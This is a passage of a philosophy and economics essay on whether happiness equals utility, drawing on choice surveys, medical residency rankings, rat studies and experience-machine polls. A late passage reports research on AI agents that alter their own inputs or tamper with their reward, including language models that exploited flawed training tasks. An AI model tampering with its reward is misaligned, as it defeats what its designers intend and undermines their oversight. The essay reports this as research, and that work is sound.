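Such mistakes help the defender. If someone buys a week's supply of ice cream expecting to enjoy it, and is sick of it by Thursday, the purchase doesn't show that they value eating ice cream they dislike. But UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* suggests that some apparent mistakes may not be mistakes, and that scientists may have misunderstood what people want. Researchers can test this by comparing people's choices with the happiness they expect when they choose, so that both rest on the same beliefs about the future.

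### More sleep or more money

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, made this comparison with 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults reached by telephone, and 633 students at Cornell University. They used 13 imaginary choices. One was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and a job that paid $140,000 but had unusual hours that allowed only about 6. Most participants said which option in each pair they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

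The answers matched 83 percent of the time on average. When they didn't, the mismatches mostly went one way. These are the students' answers for five of the choices, in percentages that leave out anyone who expected to be equally happy either way:

| Option A | Option B | Chose the happier option | Happier with A, chose B | Happier with B, chose A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep | More pay | 75 | 23 | 1 |
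| Going home for Thanksgiving | Saving the airfare | 83 | 12 | 5 |
| A more sociable college | A more selective college | 75 | 22 | 3 |
| Following a passion | A practical career | 62 | 35 | 3 |
| An apple | An orange | 95 | 3 | 2 |

If the mismatches were slips, they should be about as common in both directions, as they were for the apple and the orange. Benjamin and his co-authors included the fruit choice as a check, because they could think of no reason to choose fruit except to enjoy it. They based the college and career choices on decisions that students had listed as important in their own lives, and those choices generally matched expected happiness less closely.

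People sometimes gave up expected happiness for money rather than for something loftier. One choice was between a career that promised fame and influence after death and an easier life with a good income. In the waiting room, 14 percent chose the income even though they thought they would be happier with the legacy, while only 2 percent chose the legacy though they thought they would be happier with the income. Whenever one option offered more money, people were more likely to choose it than to expect it to make them happier.

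To find out what else mattered to the students, the researchers asked them to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness alone explained 38 percent of the variation in their choices, the other eleven aspects alone explained 21 percent, and all twelve together explained 41 percent. Among students who expected the same happiness, the aspects that best explained their choices were a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. For the choice between a passion and a practical career, expected happiness explained only 24 percent, and the other aspects added 13 percentage points.

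So happiness was easily the best single predictor of choice. Economists could reasonably use it as a rough substitute for utility, but if the two were identical, the other aspects would add nothing to the prediction once a person's happiness was known.

Some people may have looked for a contrast between the two questions because they were asked both. The average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 7.4 percentage points when different people answered each question, and 10.8 when the same people answered both. But the true rate of conflict could also be higher than it looks, because a person may sacrifice happiness on some terms and not on others. Some patients in Denver compared the legacy with three different incomes. About 12 percent gave conflicting answers at any one income, but 22 percent did so for at least one of the three.

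Only 7 percent of the students said that any of their conflicting answers were mistakes, and 23 percent thought they would regret such a choice. Weakness of will doesn't explain the results either. The researchers also asked many participants which option they would want themselves to choose, and in 28 percent of cases this differed from the one they thought they would choose. When the researchers used these answers in place of the predicted choices, the other aspects of life still mattered. This matters for the identity because what people would want themselves to choose is probably closer to what they value than what they think they would choose.

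### Where to train as a doctor

Those choices were all imaginary, but *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, 2014), by the same four economists, studies a real one. After medical school, most American doctors spend three to seven years training in a programme called a residency. Students rank the programmes that interviewed them, the programmes rank the students, and a computer matches them. The rules give students almost no reason to misstate their preferences, and most students deliberate for months.

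The researchers surveyed 561 students from 23 medical schools after they submitted their rankings but before they knew where they would go. Each student rated their top four programmes from 1 to 100 on how happy they would feel on a typical day there, how satisfied they would be with their life, and where their life would fall between the worst and best possible. They also rated features such as prestige and location.

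In 52 percent of comparisons between two of a student's four programmes, the student expected to be happier at the one they had ranked higher. They expected to be equally happy at both in 27 percent, and less happy at the higher-ranked one in 21 percent. Ratings on the scale from worst to best possible life matched the rankings more often. They were higher for the higher-ranked programme in 65 percent of comparisons and for the lower-ranked one in 17 percent.

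The researchers then estimated how much each feature mattered to the ranking and to the ratings. Suppose two programmes are identical except that one is 20 points better on a single feature. Their estimates imply these chances that a student puts the better one first:

| Feature on which it is better | In the submitted ranking | In expected happiness | In closeness to the best possible life |
|---|---|---|---|
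| Prestige and status | 62% | 50% | 54% |
| Appeal to the student's partner | 63% | 52% | 55% |
| Career prospects | 65% | 54% | 65% |
| Social life | 58% | 66% | 65% |

Prestige made students more likely to rank a programme first but had no detectable effect on how happy they expected to be there. They expected a good social life to matter more to their happiness than it did to their choice.

This also explains why choice and happiness can agree most of the time without being the same. If one hospital is better than another in nearly every respect, a student will rank it first on either measure, even if the two measures give different weights to prestige and friends. The difference shows only when a student has to give up one good thing for another, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that choice and happiness are the same. The students may also have inflated the agreement by giving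 overly high ratings to the programmes they had just ranked first.

Students who accept a hard residency could still be maximising their happiness over a lifetime, if it leads to a better career. The researchers therefore also asked how happy students expected to be in the first ten years of their careers, in the rest of their careers and after retirement. They combined these answers with expected happiness during the residency, using the weights that best predicted the rankings. The combined score favoured the higher-ranked programme in 62 percent of cases and the lower-ranked one in 28 percent. Prestige still counted for much less in the combined score than in the students' rankings.

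I think this is the best evidence that the gap isn't only a matter of timing, but students often gave all their programmes the same rating for the distant future. They may have expected no difference, or they may have had no idea how a choice of hospital would affect them at 70.

### Moving to an unhappy city

People also move to places where the residents are less happy than average. *Unhappy Cities* (Glaeser, Gottlieb and Ziv, 2014) used a government survey in which about 300,000 Americans a year rated their satisfaction with life. In Gary, Indiana, 35.9 percent were very satisfied, compared with 45.7 percent nationally. Residents of cities with little or no growth tended to be less happy, and recent arrivals in those cities were as unhappy as longer-term residents.

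The newcomers may have been getting something in return for less happiness. In 1940, people in cities that would later decline earned considerably more than people elsewhere. By 2000 their pay was no longer higher, but their housing was cheaper. The journal version of *Unhappy Cities* (2016) concludes that people do not maximise happiness alone.

This evidence is weaker than the medical students' rankings because nobody asked the newcomers how happy they had expected to be. Someone who moves to Gary for a cheap house may be less happy than the average American but happier than they would have been in Boston without one. Unhappy people may also be drawn to unhappy cities, although Glaeser and his co-authors found that differences in happiness between cities largely persisted when they followed individuals who moved.

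Some moves may be mistakes. Okulicz-Kozaryn (2024), in *Urban regrets*, found that Americans in metropolitan areas were less satisfied than people in smaller places, and were especially unlikely to say they would change almost nothing if they could live their lives over. People who had knowingly traded some happiness for higher pay would presumably have fewer regrets. But the study compares large places with small ones, not declining cities with growing ones, and the regrets may have nothing to do with where people live.

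### Happiness as one thing among others

The economist Gary Becker held that happiness is one component of utility, much as health is. People want to be healthy, but they take dangerous jobs for the pay and eat food that is bad for them. Becker (2010) argues in *Happiness and Wellbeing* that people likewise sometimes give up happiness for things they value more. His main example is immigrants who come to the United States with little money and perhaps no English. They may be unhappy for years, but many stay because they expect life to improve, especially for their children. Becker had no data on immigrants' happiness, so the example only illustrates his argument. He had developed the view with Luis Rayo. Kimball describes it in *My Experiences with Gary Becker* as very close to the one he and Willis reached at about the same time.

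An agent can value its own happiness alongside other things without violating the identity. In the equation H = G + kH, where G is the value of everything besides happiness and k is 0.5, raising G by 1 raises both happiness and utility by 2. Becker's worker can take the dangerous job and end up with more utility and worse health, but under the identity, nobody who knows what they have chosen can end up with more utility and less happiness. If Becker's immigrants are right that staying is better by their own standards, they should be happier than they would have been at home, even in the hard years.

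### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that an animal can want something more without getting more pleasure from it. In an experiment published in 1991, he and Elliot Valenstein used rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain involved in appetite. When the current was on, the rats ate eagerly. To test whether the current made food taste better, Berridge and Valenstein ran a sugar solution into the rats' mouths through a tube, so that the rats tasted it without having to seek it out, and recorded their reactions with the current on and off. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. The current did not make them lick their lips more, and it produced more signs of dislike.

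Berridge and other colleagues had already found the reverse. Rats that had lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal each other, stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when sugar reached their tongues, they reacted as normal rats do.

These experiments are good evidence that the brain can produce an urge to get something without producing more pleasure in having it. They are weaker evidence about considered values, such as those behind a student's decision to put a prestigious hospital first after months of thought. Berridge distinguishes this kind of "wanting", which the sight or smell of a reward can set off, from a desire based on what a person thinks would be good. An addict may feel a powerful urge to take a drug, expect little pleasure from it and sincerely believe that they should refuse. If they take it, their choice matches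 neither their happiness nor their values. So the experiments are a reason to doubt that choices always reveal F, but they don't show that happiness and F differ.

The rats may be a bigger problem for a defender who uses affective desire as F. An urge seems to be a way of feeling drawn to something, and the current strengthened the urge without making the food more pleasant. Heathwood could answer that affective desire requires a feeling, and that a rat's behaviour doesn't show what it feels.

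### Feeling better about the whole outcome

A defender can answer these examples the way the reader in the original LessWrong thread answered the case of the classmate who disliked his job but had a son to feed. A student who picks the practical career may likewise expect duller days but feel better when they think about the whole outcome, including the security and their parents' relief. On this view, the surveys went wrong by asking about typical days or a happier life, because people then thought about their daily moods and not about how they would feel about the whole outcome.

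The evidence gives this some support. In the Denver waiting room, 17 percent of people's choices conflicted with what they thought would make them feel happier in a typical week, but only 11 percent conflicted with what they thought would make them more satisfied with life. The medical students' ratings of how close each programme would bring them to the best possible life also fitted their rankings better than their expected happiness did. But a judgement that one's life is going well is an evaluation, and its agreement with another evaluation doesn't show that the person feels happy.

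Benjamin and colleagues also asked some of the Cornell students how happy they would feel in the few minutes after making each choice, when the whole outcome should be fresh in their minds. Their answers conflicted with their choices 22 percent of the time, as often as when other students considered their happiness with life as a whole. The defender might answer that these students were imagining guilt or relief about choosing, rather than their feelings about the outcome. That is a fair objection, and a test would have to separate the two kinds of feeling.

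The system that matches medical students to residencies would allow such a test. In 2012, 54 percent of students from American medical schools got their first choice and 15 percent got their second. Researchers could look for students who ranked one programme first but expected to be happier at their second choice. Some would get their first choice and some their second, and all would have made the same kind of decision. The programmes' preferences also affect who goes where, so the researchers would have to compare students with similar records.

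Researchers could then message the students at random times and ask how they felt. At other times, they could first ask the students to think about everything their placement meant for their lives, including what they had missed. The study would need to continue for at least a year, because the bad news of getting their second choice might disappoint students for a while, whichever theory is right.

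If the defender is right, the students who got their first choice should be happier whenever they think about the whole outcome. If they are no happier then, the reply fails. They might also be happier when asked to think about the whole outcome but less happy the rest of the time. In that case, the defender could keep the identity only for moments of reflection, which are rare for a doctor in the middle of a night shift.

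## Whether the identity would mean that agents pursue their own happiness

Even if happiness always equals F(O(W)), it doesn't follow that people pursue their own happiness in everything they do. It may seem to follow, because the world they value most is also the one that would make them happiest if they knew they were in it. But the inference fails even if we set aside the people who knowingly chose less happiness, whose choices count against the identity itself.

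Suppose the surgeon in the earlier example offers, before operating on the woman's brother, to phone her with good news whatever happens and to make sure she never learns the truth. If she is aiming for a high F(O(W)), she should accept, because the call guarantees it. If she is aiming for a high F(W), she has no reason to accept, because the call does nothing for her brother. The identity implies that the call would make her happy, but not that she wants it. Her happiness could work like a fuel gauge, which a driver uses to check the fuel level but wouldn't want stuck at full.

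Most choices don't reveal whether a person is aiming at F(W) or at her own happiness. Suppose the woman can choose between a surgeon who has a 70 percent chance of saving her brother and one who has a 50 percent chance, and that she values his survival at 10 and his death at 0. With the first surgeon, the expected value of F(W) is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If she learns the result, her happiness will be 10 with a probability of 70 percent and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is also 7. If she never learns it, she stays 70 percent confident and her happiness stays at 7. With the second surgeon, both expected values are 5, so either aim would lead her to choose the first.

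The two agree whenever she remembers what she chose and revises her beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability. They can differ if an option would deceive her, make her forget something or kill her, so the examples that separate them are strange.

### A job and a death

The reader in the LessWrong thread thought that the classmate who kept a job he disliked to feed his son was happier for it. Under the identity, this is true, because the classmate prefers the world in which his son eats and knows that he is in it. But he would go to work whether his goal was to feed his son or to be happy himself, so the example can't show which goal he had.

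The reader later decided that what matters is the happiness of anticipating an option. But enjoying the thought of an outcome is different from expecting to enjoy the outcome. On Sunday evening, the father may be pleased to think of a week in which his son eats, although he will dislike most of that week. If his goal were the pleasant thought, he could get it more easily by having someone convince him that his son had plenty to eat.

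In the reader's other example, they would choose their own death over a year of agony for every other mind. The thought of a universe without that agony pleases them, but after their death they perceive no world and so have no happiness, even though F(W) can still be high.

Someone could reply that the reader would be choosing the great satisfaction of their last moments. In *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, Peter de Blanc (2009) considers this reply and finds it psychologically unrealistic. He suspects that brains count joy and pain in something like tally marks and so can't count very high, though he admits he has no good reference for this. Suppose letting the agony happen would give the reader one terrible year with a happiness of −50 and then forty years at 5, for a total of 150. To get as much happiness out of one last minute, they would have to be almost 16 million times as happy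 as in one of those forty years.

A commenter on de Blanc's post pointed out that the reader might instead feel guilty for the rest of their life. At −5 a year for forty years, their total would be −250, and death would be the happier option. Another commenter removed the guilt by asking whether you would kill someone for $100 if a drug then made you forget it and you could never find out. Apart from some unpleasant minutes before the drug took effect, you would perceive a world in which you had $100 more and had killed nobody. One participant expected quite a few acquaintances to say yes for $100,000. But if they cared only about the world they would later perceive, they should need very little money to agree.

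### The judging mind and the minds it imagines

De Blanc mainly disputes an argument that nobody can value anything except experiences. According to this argument, because the outside world affects your decisions only through the state of your mind, your utility function must apply to states of mind, and you can compare outcomes only by the experiences you expect to have. De Blanc calls such a utility function perception-determined. One that measures pleasure minus pain qualifies, unlike one that counts living humans.

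He answers by describing how you might evaluate a plan. You imagine the futures it might lead to. For each one, you could work out what would happen to you, subtract your pain from your pleasure, and call the result the utility of that future. You would then average the utilities, weighting each by its probability. But you could just as well calculate utility from anything else in the imagined future, such as how many people have ice cream cones, and your preferences would still meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. All of these calculations take place in your present mind, but their inputs don't have to come from the future mind you imagine. The argument for perception-determined utility depends on confusing these two minds.

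When the classmate imagines keeping his job, he imagines a boy eating dinner and a bored man at work. He imagines and scores this outcome in his own head, but he can base the score on the boy.

A commenter objected that this doesn't refute perception-determined utility functions, since an agent could consistently care only about how many paperclips it sees. The commenter is right, but de Blanc needs only the weaker conclusion that an agent doesn't have to be like this. The identity doesn't change that, because an agent can correctly predict how happy it would be in each imagined future and still choose among those futures by their utility.

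### Two pills

Another comment on the post describes a choice in which the two numbers have opposite signs. Your best friend is dying, and you can have only one of two pills. If he swallows pill A, he recovers, but he gives off a chemical that convinces you for the rest of your life that he died, and you never meet him again. If you swallow pill B, he dies, but you believe for the rest of your life that he is well and living on another planet, and you sometimes hallucinate a pleasant conversation with him. Suppose you value his being alive at 10 and his being dead at −10, and nothing else matters to you here.

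| Choice | What happens to him | What you believe | F(W) | F(O(W)), your happiness under the identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill A | He lives | He died | 10 | −10 |
| Pill B | He dies | He is well | −10 | 10 |

Here you choose between the pills knowing how happy each will make you, whereas the person in the earlier case of the friend and the altered brain was not asked to choose. The commenter presumes that you will choose pill A. If you do, you are aiming at F(W) even though you expect to be unhappy as a result, and the identity can still hold the whole time.

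A defender of the view that people pursue their happiness could point out that pill A makes you happier at first. Until the chemical takes effect, you know that your friend will live, so F(O(W)) is 10. With pill B, you spend those minutes knowing that he will die. But if you were after happiness, you would hardly give up decades of it for a few good minutes. At most, the initial happiness shows that you choose whichever option feels better to choose, not that you choose it for the sake of the feeling.

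Another commenter objected that if you can't distinguish the hallucinated friend from the real one, the hallucination may be as conscious as he was. In that case, F(W) might not be so low with pill B. Replacing the conversations with an occasional forged postcard avoids this problem.

### Only perceptions to go on

An agent never has direct access to the world, and this leads to a further objection. Everything the agent knows comes from its senses and its own internal state. If it cares about the world, it must work out from its perceptions what the world is like before it can apply its utility function. One commenter concluded that any utility function an agent can calculate is a function of its perceptions.

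This is true in one sense, but it doesn't mean that you should choose pill B. You now have good evidence that pill B will kill your friend. If you swallow it and then get cheerful postcards from him, the whole history is strong evidence that he is dead and somebody forged the postcards. You can give that history a low score now, even though your later self will have forgotten the pill and will believe the postcards. So a function of only your actions and perceptions can still favour pill A, provided that it uses them as evidence about your friend. It would favour pill B if it gave high scores to the cheerful postcards themselves, or to your later belief in them.

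The same distinction matters in theoretical work on artificial agents, whether or not such agents feel anything. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers agents with a "delusion box" that lets them alter their own inputs. A reinforcement-learning agent values a reward signal, which is one of its inputs, so once it was sure enough that the box existed, it would use it to receive the maximum reward at every step. Daniel Dewey argued in the same year that such agents would alter their surroundings to get rewards, whether or not this achieved what their designers wanted. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model. Hibbard compared this to his concern for his dogs, which he believed were resting in the kitchen, though he could neither see nor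 hear them. In one of his examples, an agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts a changing variable. It averages 0.875 if it watches the variable and 0.5 if it overwrites its own view of it, so it has no reason to delude itself. Hibbard showed this only for simple examples, and his method works only if the designer's description of what matters fits something in the model the agent learns.

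Recent work still includes agents that value their inputs. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a very general utility function to AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, but the function still applies to histories of the agent's interactions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) restates the argument that an agent trained to maximise reward would do best by tampering with the reward if it could. Researchers have also begun to study reward tampering in language models. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes interfering with how a reward is measured from exploiting a measurement that works as designed but poorly captures what the designers wanted. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) cites experiments in which language models learned to exploit flawed training tasks and then tampered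 with their own reward.

### Happiness added up over time

One writer on LessWrong proposed the contrary, that a person's utility function is only their happiness added up over time. The writer argued that people have a built-in capacity for happiness but no built-in utility function, and that it would be too much of a coincidence if they had reasoned their way to values that almost matched what makes them happy.

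The writer thought of happiness as roughly the rate at which utility is rising, much as in the theories on which happiness responds to news. On this view, adding up a person's happiness gives the total rise in perceived utility rather than in utility itself, because happiness responds to what the person perceives. Suppose that you already expect your friend to die, and F(O(W)) is −6. Pill A lowers it to −10, for a total happiness of −4, and pill B raises it to 10, for a total of 16. If happiness equals F(O(W)) itself, as the identity implies, pill B still gives you more happiness, since you would spend the rest of your life at 10 rather than −10. Anyone who would choose pill A therefore has a utility function that isn't a sum of their own happiness.

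The coincidence has other explanations. If the identity is true, happiness matches values because it depends on them. People may also acquire values from what they enjoy. You may have grown fond of your friend because he was good company, and still want him to live when you know you will never enjoy his company again.

### The experience machine

The commenter who invented the pills only presumed that people would choose pill A. The closest evidence comes from surveys about Nozick's experience machine. A person in the machine might believe they had written a great poem or brought about world peace, and would not remember plugging in. The identity implies that they would be very happy, but F(W) could be low because the poem and the peace would not exist.

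Most people say they would refuse. Weijers found in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) that 66 of 79 students preferred reality. In PhilPapers' 2020 *Survey Results*, 77 percent of 1,642 philosophers would not enter the machine or leaned against entering, and 13 percent would enter or leaned toward it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of those who refused to enter the machine in Weijers's study did not accept the terms of the example and worried, for instance, that the machine might break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities, and one philosopher in a different study could not ignore "my husband and son". The encyclopedia counts such moral concerns as a distortion because Nozick's question is about what would be good for the person in the machine, but they are still evidence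 about what people pursue. Someone who stays out of the machine for their son's sake is aiming at something besides their own happiness.

A more serious objection is that people may prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. Only 3 of 24 chose to leave when real life meant a maximum security prison, and about half did when it meant being a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard took this as a sign that people are reluctant to abandon the life they know, whether or not it is real. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) defends a similar explanation.

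If De Brigard is right, refusing the machine is only weak evidence that people value reality. It also isn't evidence that they pursue their own happiness, since they are turning down a happier life. Reluctance to leave the machine may not be irrational, because a person who leaves loses everyone they know, a suggestion that *Experience machine experiments* credits to Basil Smith. The prison result shows even less, because people can value reality without valuing it enough to go to prison.

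Weijers tried to remove the preference for a familiar life by asking about a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and had had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences there. About 55 percent thought the machine would be best for Boris. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose real life.

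The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. The encyclopedia adds that Boris loses nothing if they choose reality, so even someone unsure whether reality matters would choose it. The result therefore can't show how much people value reality. But if they value it at all for its own sake, they care about more than happiness, at least when they judge what is best for a stranger.

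The choice between the two pills would make a better survey question. Your friend is dying, so neither pill preserves the life you know, and you have to give up happiness to save him. The question is also about what you would do, not what would be good for you.

Matthew Silverstein argues that even people who refuse the experience machine are moved by pleasure, because the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires. The encyclopedia replies that this relies on unconscious desires that nobody has shown to exist. It accepts that some people may refuse partly because the thought of plugging in distresses them. But the distress would last only minutes and be forgotten in the machine, so turning down a lifetime of bliss only to avoid it would be a very bad way to pursue their own happiness.
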